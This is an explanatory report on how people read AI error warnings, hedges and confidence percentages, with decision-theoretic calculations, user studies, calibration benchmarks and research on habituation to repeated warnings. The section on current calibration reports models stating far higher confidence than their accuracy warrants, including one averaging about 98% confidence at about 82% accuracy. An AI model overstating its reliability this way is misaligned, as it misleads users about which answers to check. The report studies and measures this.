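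A much more accurate warning can make up for the lower base rate. The warning in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to under 4%, while still catching 80% of errors, to keep a predictive value of 31% when 2% of answers are wrong. This is possible for some tasks. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for claims in peer reviews that the reviewed paper did not support. Experts had found such claims in 20 of 1,161 real reviews. A detector built for the purpose flagged all 20 but also 252 others, so only 7% of its warnings were justified. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 17 justified warnings for every 3 false ones.

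### Information and the constant message

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a warning reduces uncertainty, whatever the reader then does about it. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When 10% of answers are wrong, a reader's uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong is 0.469 bits. The warning appears on 26% of answers, and 31% of those are wrong, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Knowing whether the warning has appeared lowers the average uncertainty to 0.364 bits, so the warning supplies about 0.105 bits per answer. When 2% of answers are wrong, the same warning lowers the uncertainty from 0.141 to 0.118 bits, supplying only about 0.023. Much of the difference arises because a more accurate AI leaves less uncertainty to remove,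 and the share that the warning removes falls only from 22% to 17%.

A disclaimer that appears on every answer gives the reader no information about which answers are wrong. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so by Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with the disclaimer is wrong equals the base rate. If 10% of answers are wrong, then 10% of answers with the disclaimer are wrong. A warning placed at random on half of all answers is equally uninformative.

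A disclaimer can still teach a new user how reliable the AI is overall. Suppose the user believes that 1% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 10%. If a disclaimer corrects this belief, it also changes how the user should read a warning on a particular answer. A user who believes the 1% figure would take the warning in the example to mean a 4% chance of error, when the true chance is 31%. But a message like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't include an error rate, so it may not correct the belief by much, and a user who already knows the rate learns nothing from seeing the message again.

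### Adding the reader's own judgement

A reader may also have evidence besides the warning, such as knowledge of the subject or a figure that looks odd. Suppose the reader has a kind of doubt that is three times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. In the system with 2% errors, the warning raises the odds of an error to 4 to 49, and the doubt triples them to 12 to 49, a probability of about 20%. A warning too weak to act on alone can therefore be enough to make an already suspicious reader act.

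The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If an unfamiliar name triggers both the warning and the reader's doubt, the reader is counting the same clue twice. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the alarm and the person as a single detection system whose two parts receive noisy, partly overlapping information. They showed that the usual practice of tuning an alarm to perform best by itself does not give the best performance for the pair, because the result also depends on how the person monitors the system and how busy they are.

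Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a yes-or-no warning can add at best. They measured the ability to detect errors by d′, the distance between the average scores of right and wrong cases in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the 80%/20% warning gives about 1.7. If a person and a warning each have a d′ of 1, the best they can do together is about 1.3. A warning with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same person only to about 1.08. If the warning has a d′ of 2, adding the person's judgment raises the combined d′ to just 2.06.

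These are upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assumed independent evidence and a person who weighs it perfectly. In practice, a person can do worse than they would with no warning by trusting a poor one too much, or worse than the warning alone by overruling a very good one. Part of the limit comes from the yes-or-no format, which doesn't distinguish a slightly suspicious answer from a very suspicious one. Two equally good sources that kept all their information would reach 1.41 instead of 1.3. A percentage therefore has an advantage over a simple flag if the reader can interpret it.

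### When a check is worth making

A warning is useful in practice if it leads people to check the right answers. The rule is the same as for unflagged advice, but with the predictive value in place of the overall error rate:

check if predictive value × loss avoided > cost of a check

Suppose an undetected error wastes ten minutes, a check takes one minute, and checking always finds the error in time to avoid the whole loss. A warning with a predictive value of 31% is worth checking, because the check saves 3.1 minutes on average. At 7.5%, the check saves an average of only 0.75 minutes, less than the time it takes, so it isn't worth making. The totals over 1,000 answers are as follows.

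| Policy | 100 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1,000 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Check flagged answers only | 460 minutes | 252 minutes |
| Check everything | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

In the first system, following the warnings saves 540 minutes. In the second, it wastes 52 minutes, although each warning still carries some information. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) point out in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that a warning has no practical value to someone who would do the same thing without it. In their experiment, 207 people could pay $5 to protect themselves against a possible $20 loss, and they stated how much they would pay for a warning. When the chance of loss was 10% or 20%, they offered about 61 cents more for warnings prone to false alarms than those warnings were worth to a person indifferent to risk. People don't seem to discount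 a warning enough when the event is rare.

Weather forecasters use a version of this rule, which Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply to Aesop's fable. They assume that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and can save $600, so the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if nine alarms in ten were false, they would roughly break even. On these figures, the villagers gave up too early, after two or three false alarms. (Roulston and Smith use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that prove false, which is a different quantity from the share of right answers that trigger a warning.)

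The time limits in the AI example give the same 10% cutoff, but the cutoff changes with the stakes. With a one-minute check, the warning in the 10%-error system changes the best decision only if an error wastes between about 3 and 37 minutes. If an error wastes less time than that, even flagged answers aren't worth checking, and if it wastes more, unflagged answers are worth checking too. In the 2%-error system, the range is about 13 to 197 minutes. The warning is therefore still useful to some people after the AI's improvement, though they may now be people with more at stake.

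### Checks that fail and errors that ruin

Checks sometimes miss the error, which lowers the expected saving. For the 31% warning, a check that finds every error saves an expected 3.1 minutes, but one that finds 30% of errors saves about 0.9, less than the minute it takes. A check must find about a third of errors to save as much time as it takes. A user who has learned that their checks rarely find errors may be right to stop checking, even if many of the flagged answers are wrong.

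A catastrophic loss has the opposite effect. Suppose an error wastes 10,000 minutes, or about a week. If the warning has a predictive value of 7.5%, a flagged answer carries an expected loss of 755 minutes and an unflagged one about 51. Both justify a one-minute check, so the warning no longer determines whether to check, although it may show where to check most carefully. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, suggests mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the system is estimated to be. If a check finds only half of the errors, it is still worth making, but each flagged answer retains an expected loss of 377 minutes. The user then needs a better safeguard or should not give the AI that task.

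Most checks are also not all-or-nothing, since people can read an answer for ten seconds or an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this choice and finds that mistakes about the AI's error rate are costlier in one direction. If a worker thinks the AI is wrong m times less often than it really is, the loss from checking too little is proportional to

m − 1 − ln m

The penalty for underestimating the error rate by a factor of three (m = 3) is about 0.90 on this scale, compared with about 0.43 for overestimating it by the same factor (m = 1/3). Anyone unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking more. The model also predicts that if people adjust their checking correctly, a better AI will save them time without reducing the number of errors that get through, because they will check less. This holds until errors are so rare that the best policy is not to check at all.

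Making checks faster can make a weak warning useful again. If a link to the relevant passage cuts the check from a minute to half a minute, the 7.5% warning becomes worth following, since 0.75 minutes is more than half a minute. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the effort of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Extracting a figure from a document is a good task for AI because a person can verify the figure at a glance. Checking a difficult judgement may take nearly as long as making it.

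### Ignoring a warning on purpose

If checking a warning is expected to lose more than it gains, ignoring the warning is the correct decision. Getty and colleagues found similar behaviour in the laboratory. Their participants earned bonuses for performing well on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings, so each response took attention from the tracking task. They responded quickly when the warnings' predictive value was high and mostly slowly when it was low, which was close to the best strategy given the rewards.

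Whether the reader can check a warning also matters. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an alarm with an 80% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate warned of faulty products, and participants had to accept or reject each alarm without further evidence. The researchers varied the alarm's predictive value from 10% to 90% only by changing how many products were faulty. A right decision earned as many points as a wrong one lost. At a predictive value of 10%, a participant who ignored every alarm would be right nine times out of ten. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring every alarm rational if missing a fault isn't much worse than responding to a false alarm, but not from the standpoint of safety.

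People who don't respond to a warning may have read it, judged it correctly and carried on, so a low response rate does not by itself show that they have stopped noticing it. A high response rate does not prove good judgement either, since participants in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to what they were judging.

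To tell whether a user chose to ignore a warning or failed to notice it, researchers need to know the warning's predictive value, how much time and effort a check takes, how much harm an error would do and, ideally, whether the user saw the warning. They can also change the stakes. If users who ignore a warning on a restaurant's opening hours start checking when the same warning appears on a drug dose, they were probably still noticing it. If they ignore it there too, they may have stopped seeing it, or they may doubt that a check would find the error.

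## How people read and misread AI confidence signals

Hedges and percentages can vary from answer to answer, so they can help a reader decide which answers to check. Readers can go wrong with them in three ways. They may trust a badly calibrated signal, such as "95%" on answers that are right 70% of the time. They may misunderstand a good signal, for example by taking "80%" to mean that four fifths of the answer is true. Or they may treat the signal as a replacement for checking. Better calibration would fix only the first of these problems.

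### Hedges in the wording of an answer

In an influential early experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 participants eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates.

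| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. Participants without any AI were the most accurate, which is not surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

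The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. Participants benefited because the hedges made them trust the AI less, and the AI was often wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could make participants less accurate. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedging at random helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

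First-person hedges may also have made people more skeptical of answers without hedges. When an answer without a hedge was wrong, participants in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. "I'm not sure" may have worked partly as a general reminder that the system was unreliable. Participants' explanations fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability, which would be a reason to ignore the hedge.

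In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Records of ordinary conversations show a much weaker pattern. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Compared with simply carrying on, users were about 1.10 times as likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after a hedged answer as after an unhedged one. When people wanted technical help, they were slightly more likely to check a hedged answer and less likely to dispute it. The records don't show whether users searched the internet themselves, and chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway, so the true effect of a hedge could be larger or smaller.

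### What is lost between the model and the reader

Steyvers and colleagues compared the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with people's confidence in the models' answers. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations achieved only about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

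The researchers then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" into their explanations, regardless of the models' internal confidence. Participants' estimates followed the wording closely. To simulate a chatbot that hedges at the right times, the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

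Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most knew little about the subjects, so they could see that an answer might be wrong without knowing a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The same hedge could be more useful to a reader who can search the web or ask a colleague.

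### Different meanings for the same signal

A consistent signal can still mislead if the reader attaches a different meaning to it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people and language models use 115 expressions of uncertainty. They compiled the probability that people attach to each expression from earlier psychology studies, based on an average of 336 ratings. "Impossible" was rated 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use these expressions in their answers, converted each expression into the probability people attach to it, and tested whether answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right.

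The numbers performed better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they performed worse than chance. The results were mixed partly because the models often used words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people would.

Suppose a model writes "possibly" on answers that are right 80% of the time, and a reader takes the word to mean 40%. The reader will reject many right answers even though the model uses the word consistently. If a model writes "very likely" on answers that are right only half the time, the reader will accept many wrong ones. Duan and colleagues propose using each model's record to learn how often its answers are right when it uses a given expression. Software can do this easily, but a person who uses several chatbots would have to learn what the expressions mean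 for each one.

People also disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence signals. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

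These interpretations lead to different behaviour. If "85%" is the chance that a drug dose is correct, the reader should look it up. If it means that the system has already verified the dose, looking it up seems pointless. If it means that the answer closely follows a source, the reader should ask whether the source is reliable. The eight interviews show that even an accurate percentage needs an explanation, but they are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

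Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The share who said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident ranged from 79% for health advice to 42% for games and role-play. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave.

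### A large test of different signals

In the third part of their research, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. The answer came with one of the following:

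- no signal
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a separate chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources plus wording that suggested high or low confidence

The researchers varied the level of confidence independently of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

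The signals had a small effect on how accurate participants thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, participants gave answers with a high-confidence signal an average of 3.77 and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The signals were uninformative, yet they affected ratings about as much as correctness did, with right answers averaging 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

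The type of signal mattered even less, accounting for only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in the first ratings. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but participants in the experiment trusted chatbots with percentages the least, 0.13 standard deviations less than chatbots with a plain label. Participants considered medical answers less accurate than the others, whatever signal came with them.

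Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Correctness explained almost half of the variation in trust, and participants trusted a chatbot that had been right nearly two standard deviations more than one that had been wrong. People need confidence signals before they know whether an answer is right, so this result doesn't show that the signals are useless. The small effects measured before participants learned whether the answer was right are stronger evidence against the signals. However, participants had no decision to make and no way to check anything, so the experiment measured their impressions rather than their reliance.

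### Signals as a replacement for checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded whether people checked. Their 192 participants, nearly all with university degrees but none in medical jobs, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four. They could open the links in each answer or use a search panel beside it. A quarter of them saw the answers without any confidence signal. The others saw one of three displays:

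- **Whole answer:** a bar with a single percentage.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading, darker for less probable words, much like the coloured tokens of Bo and colleagues.

Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% but did not make it more selective, so participants did not use the shading to pick out wrong answers. Some participants said it guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise". The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people about individual parts of the answer, which made them more willing to accept the whole.

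The diagram of reasoning steps had no effect on agreement, but it reduced checking. Participants with the diagram opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those without a signal, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of internal verification. But the diagram's percentages came from the same model that wrote the answer, so studying them was not an independent check.

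The single percentage had no significant effect on agreement or checking but, like the diagram, it made participants less confident in their own final answers. One participant wrote that an uncertainty of around 50% had prompted a serious attempt to check, but lower confidence did not lead to more checking in the group as a whole.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences. This allows a more favourable view of the diagram, because people who saw it checked less and did about as well. They also seem to have skipped searches mainly when they didn't need them, searching the web on about 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The group without a signal showed no significant difference between the two cases.

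However, checking helped little in this experiment. One participant who reported searching carefully, and who felt very confident, got only half of the questions right. Skipping checks could do more harm on questions where one click would reveal the error. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The shading used word probabilities, while the other two used percentages that the model stated when asked, and only the diagram laid out the argument. The rise in agreement when words were shaded was barely significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so this result needs to be replicated.

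### Length and tone as unintended signals

Readers also judge answers by features that nobody designed as confidence signals, such as length. Steyvers and colleagues compared bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A", typically nine words long, with short explanations of about 24 to 34 words and long ones of about 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

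A conversational tone has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, begun at Penn State, in which 477 people tried a supposed AI health assistant. All its answers were false, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. According to the researchers, the tone weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

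The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether a friendly tone also helps people accept good advice. But if a chatbot is equally friendly in all its answers, its tone is no more useful for identifying errors than a standing disclaimer, and it raises trust where the disclaimer lowers it.

Some participants also had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half used it when it was optional. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked a button, and a small warning icon alone did not lower it. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the optional button may explain only part of the drop.

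Appeals to authority, such as "research shows", are another unintended signal. Biswas and Lin's software detected them in 31.9% of the chatbot answers they analysed for users' reactions, but found a web address in only 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false positives, which still leaves about 16 answers with an appeal to authority for every one with a web address. An answer can therefore sound well sourced without giving the reader a source to check, although some chatbots may have shown sources that the saved records omit.

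### How accurate stated confidence is now

Whether people should trust a stated percentage depends heavily on the model. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions included calculations, puzzles about moving objects, and requests for a particular word in a well-known book. Some had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day.

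The researchers scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, did worst, at 0.367. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same family.

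The Brier score depends on accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, and therefore better, because its confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so not every model is overconfident.

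More recent models also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so a user would have had little basis for choosing which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on straightforward questions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

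Models can be much further off when they predict their own success on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, it forecast an average 61.7% chance of success, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

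The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the numbers to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to estimate its chance of success. The model chose the problems itself, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Predicting success before starting is also a different task from judging a finished answer.

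In all these tests, researchers asked for a number. Few chatbot users do that, so most people still judge an answer by its wording, length and tone.

### Trust after confident mistakes

Confident mistakes can also damage trust in later answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a 60-round betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers, and participants had only the stated confidence to guide their bets.

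One group saw reasonably informative AI confidence figures in every round. A second group saw them for ten rounds, then saw five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then saw informative figures again for 45 rounds. After the five mistakes, the second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group. Its members also became worse at judging when the AI was right, with 78% of their bets correct instead of 89%.

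A third group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. This reduced their bets less than confident mistakes did, but it lowered their winnings almost as much. After the unusual rounds, they earned about 4.2 cents per round, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident mistakes and 5.2 for the group that saw neither. An overly cautious signal can therefore reduce people's earnings even if they resent it less.

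The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes. A single mistake had no clear effect on later bets, three lowered them by an estimated 0.8 cents, and five lowered them by 1.4. Seven or nine did not lower bets further, but people who saw nine were right on only 72% of their bets up to round 40. In the last 20 rounds, this rose to 84%, yet their average bet barely rose, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. These participants were learning to interpret the signal again but remained reluctant to bet on it.

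Some of this caution was sensible, because by round 15 every answer with more than 85% confidence had been wrong, and participants didn't know the bad run was over. Warren and colleagues found a small, related effect. Trust fell further after the reveal if the chatbot had shown high confidence, though this may be partly because it started higher.

Participants in both experiments learned the right answer straight away. Jones and colleagues found that without such feedback, an AI advisor's bad record did not reduce people's reliance on it. A confident mistake damages trust only if the user discovers it; otherwise, the user may keep trusting both the answer and the confidence signal.

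## Habituation: how repetition wears down attention

In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people relied less on a confidence signal after it had misled them. But people can stop responding to a signal because they have seen it many times, even if it has always been right. This process is called habituation, and psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century in species ranging from worms with a few hundred neurons to humans.

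### Definition and characteristics

*Habituation to pain* quotes the standard modern definition, by Rankin and colleagues (2009), which describes habituation as a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and does not involve sensory adaptation or tiredness of the senses or muscles. In an example from *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, a cat turns its head towards a ringing bell. If the bell rings repeatedly, the cat turns less often and less far. Recordings from the first relay in the brain's hearing pathway show unchanged electrical activity, so the cat's hearing has not adapted to the sound. Its muscles aren't tired either, since a different stimulus can still make it turn as far as it did at first.

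Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* lists the nine characteristics that Thompson and Spencer (1966) drew up. Rankin and colleagues revised them and added a tenth, that some effects can last for hours, days or weeks. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the revised list in full. The table gives the characteristics that matter most for warnings, with invented examples.

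| Characteristic | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The response falls with repetition, often steeply at first, and then levels off | A user reads a warning once, skims it the next time and soon barely glances at it |
| Recovery | The response partly returns after a break | The user reads more of the warning after a holiday |
| Faster decline after each recovery | Repeated rounds of exposure and rest make the response fall more quickly | A week after the holiday, the user is skimming again |
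| Frequency | Shorter intervals produce a faster or deeper decline | Ten warnings in an hour wear off more than ten in a month |
| Intensity | Responses to weak stimuli decline faster, and responses to very intense ones may not decline at all | A line of grey text wears off sooner than a siren |
| Generalisation | The decline spreads to similar stimuli | The user skims a new warning that looks like the old one |
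| Dishabituation | A different stimulus restores the response to the original one | After an unexpected alarm, the user reads the old warning again |

The effects of repetition can also keep building after the response has reached its lowest level, which can delay recovery. Someone who already ignores a warning completely may therefore need a longer break from it after another hundred exposures.

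*The mechanism of dishabituation* treats dishabituation and the response to novelty as separate tests of habituation, though the two are easy to confuse. If a familiar grey warning turns red, people may look at it because it is new. If they then pay more attention to the grey version when it returns, that is dishabituation. Designers who keep changing a warning's appearance rely mainly on novelty.

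### Fatigue, habit and choice

Tired people respond less to everything, whereas habituation mostly affects the repeated stimulus and others like it. Researchers can therefore test for tiredness by showing something new. If people respond to it as strongly as they first did to the repeated stimulus, tiredness did not cause the later decline.

Habituation is hard to distinguish from a reasoned decision to ignore a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) points out that people may also pay less attention to a warning because they recognise it at a glance, and still do what it asks. Researchers therefore need to measure how much people look at a warning separately from whether they follow it.

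Habit is another possible explanation for a quick click. Vance and colleagues describe habits as learned sequences of acts that a cue sets off automatically, and habituation as an involuntary loss of attention that requires no action. Someone who taps "Allow" as soon as a box appears may be tapping out of habit, even if they notice the box. The two often develop together because most pop-up warnings make people click something.

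### Why the response fades

Researchers agree on the characteristics of habituation but not on its mechanism. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti describe the main theories in *Context-Specific Habituation* (2021). In Sokolov's comparator theory, from the early 1960s, the brain stores a model of a repeated stimulus and compares each new input with that model. A mismatch triggers an orienting response, in which attention turns towards the stimulus. The better the match, the more the brain suppresses that response.

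This could explain why people overlook new wording in a familiar dialog box, since the change may be too small a mismatch to attract attention. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its message changed.

Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed a rival theory without a stored model. In their theory, one neural pathway responds less with each repetition, a separate system raises general arousal, and the visible response combines the two. This explains why people or animals sometimes respond more strongly to the first few repetitions before their response declines.

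The psychologist Allan Wagner proposed a third theory, in which a stimulus has less effect while a memory of its last appearance is still active. His model represents a stimulus as a large set of elements that can be inactive, active or refractory, meaning temporarily unavailable. In a worked example by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, a brief stimulus activates 80% of the elements. At each later time step, 10% of the active elements become refractory and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. After *n* steps, these rules give

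refractory share = 0.98ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

If the stimulus reappears after 32 steps, about half of the elements are still refractory, so the second response is about half as strong as the first. After 250 steps, almost all the elements are available again. The model thus predicts that responses decline more when the stimulus repeats at short intervals, and that they recover after a break.

Wagner's theory also predicts that people associate a repeated stimulus with its surroundings, which makes habituation last longer there than elsewhere. Dissegna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to ignore a distracting flash on a picture of the countryside. The next day, the flash distracted them again only if the background had changed to an industrial landscape. Other experiments measured sweating and found no effect of surroundings. It is therefore uncertain whether someone who ignores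 a warning in one app would notice the same warning in another.

Hall and Rodriguez propose a newer theory of habituation, in which a stimulus becomes less noticeable because no consequence follows it. If they are right, habituation is closer to learned discounting, the response to repeated false alarms, than the usual definitions suggest.

### Brain activity and eye movements

Early research on computer security often assumed habituation without measuring it. Vance and colleagues list 11 earlier studies, seven of which inferred habituation from other evidence. In one of these, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and of those who did, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. This is plausible, but people may not know why they ignored something, especially if habituation is involuntary.

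More direct evidence came from functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate brain activity. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. They also tested *polymorphic* warnings, whose appearance changes from one showing to the next. People habituated less to these than to conventional warnings, both in brain imaging and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

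Those measurements didn't show whether people would recover overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements for five days, testing each person at the same time of day. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each. Twenty security warnings appeared four times a day in a fixed form. Another 20 also appeared four times a day, once with a warning symbol, once with a red background, once with a jiggle and once with a zoom. The researchers chose these variations because they had held attention best of the 12 they had tested earlier. The remaining images were ordinary software screens, and 20 of them were new each day, which helped separate habituation from tiredness.

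Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings recurred within a day, and activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain, fell from day to day. Participants' eyes also rested on fewer points of each warning, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition lowered the count by about 0.31 for fixed warnings and 0.20 for polymorphic ones. The count recovered by an average of 0.37 overnight, about half of the day's loss, so the loss accumulated over the week.

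Even on the fifth day, when participants saw each warning for the 17th to 20th time, their eyes still rested on it for about 2.1 of the three seconds, compared with 2.3 on the first day. They had to rate each warning's severity and had little else to look at, so office workers with a task to finish would probably look away sooner. Looking time declined more slowly for polymorphic warnings, but people didn't necessarily look at them longer in total. The researchers adjusted for different starting levels because people couldn't fix their eyes on a warning while it was moving.

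### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students over 15 weekdays to find out whether people also heed warnings less when they are repeated. The students thought the study was about how people rank apps. Each day, they installed three little-known apps on their own Android phones from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

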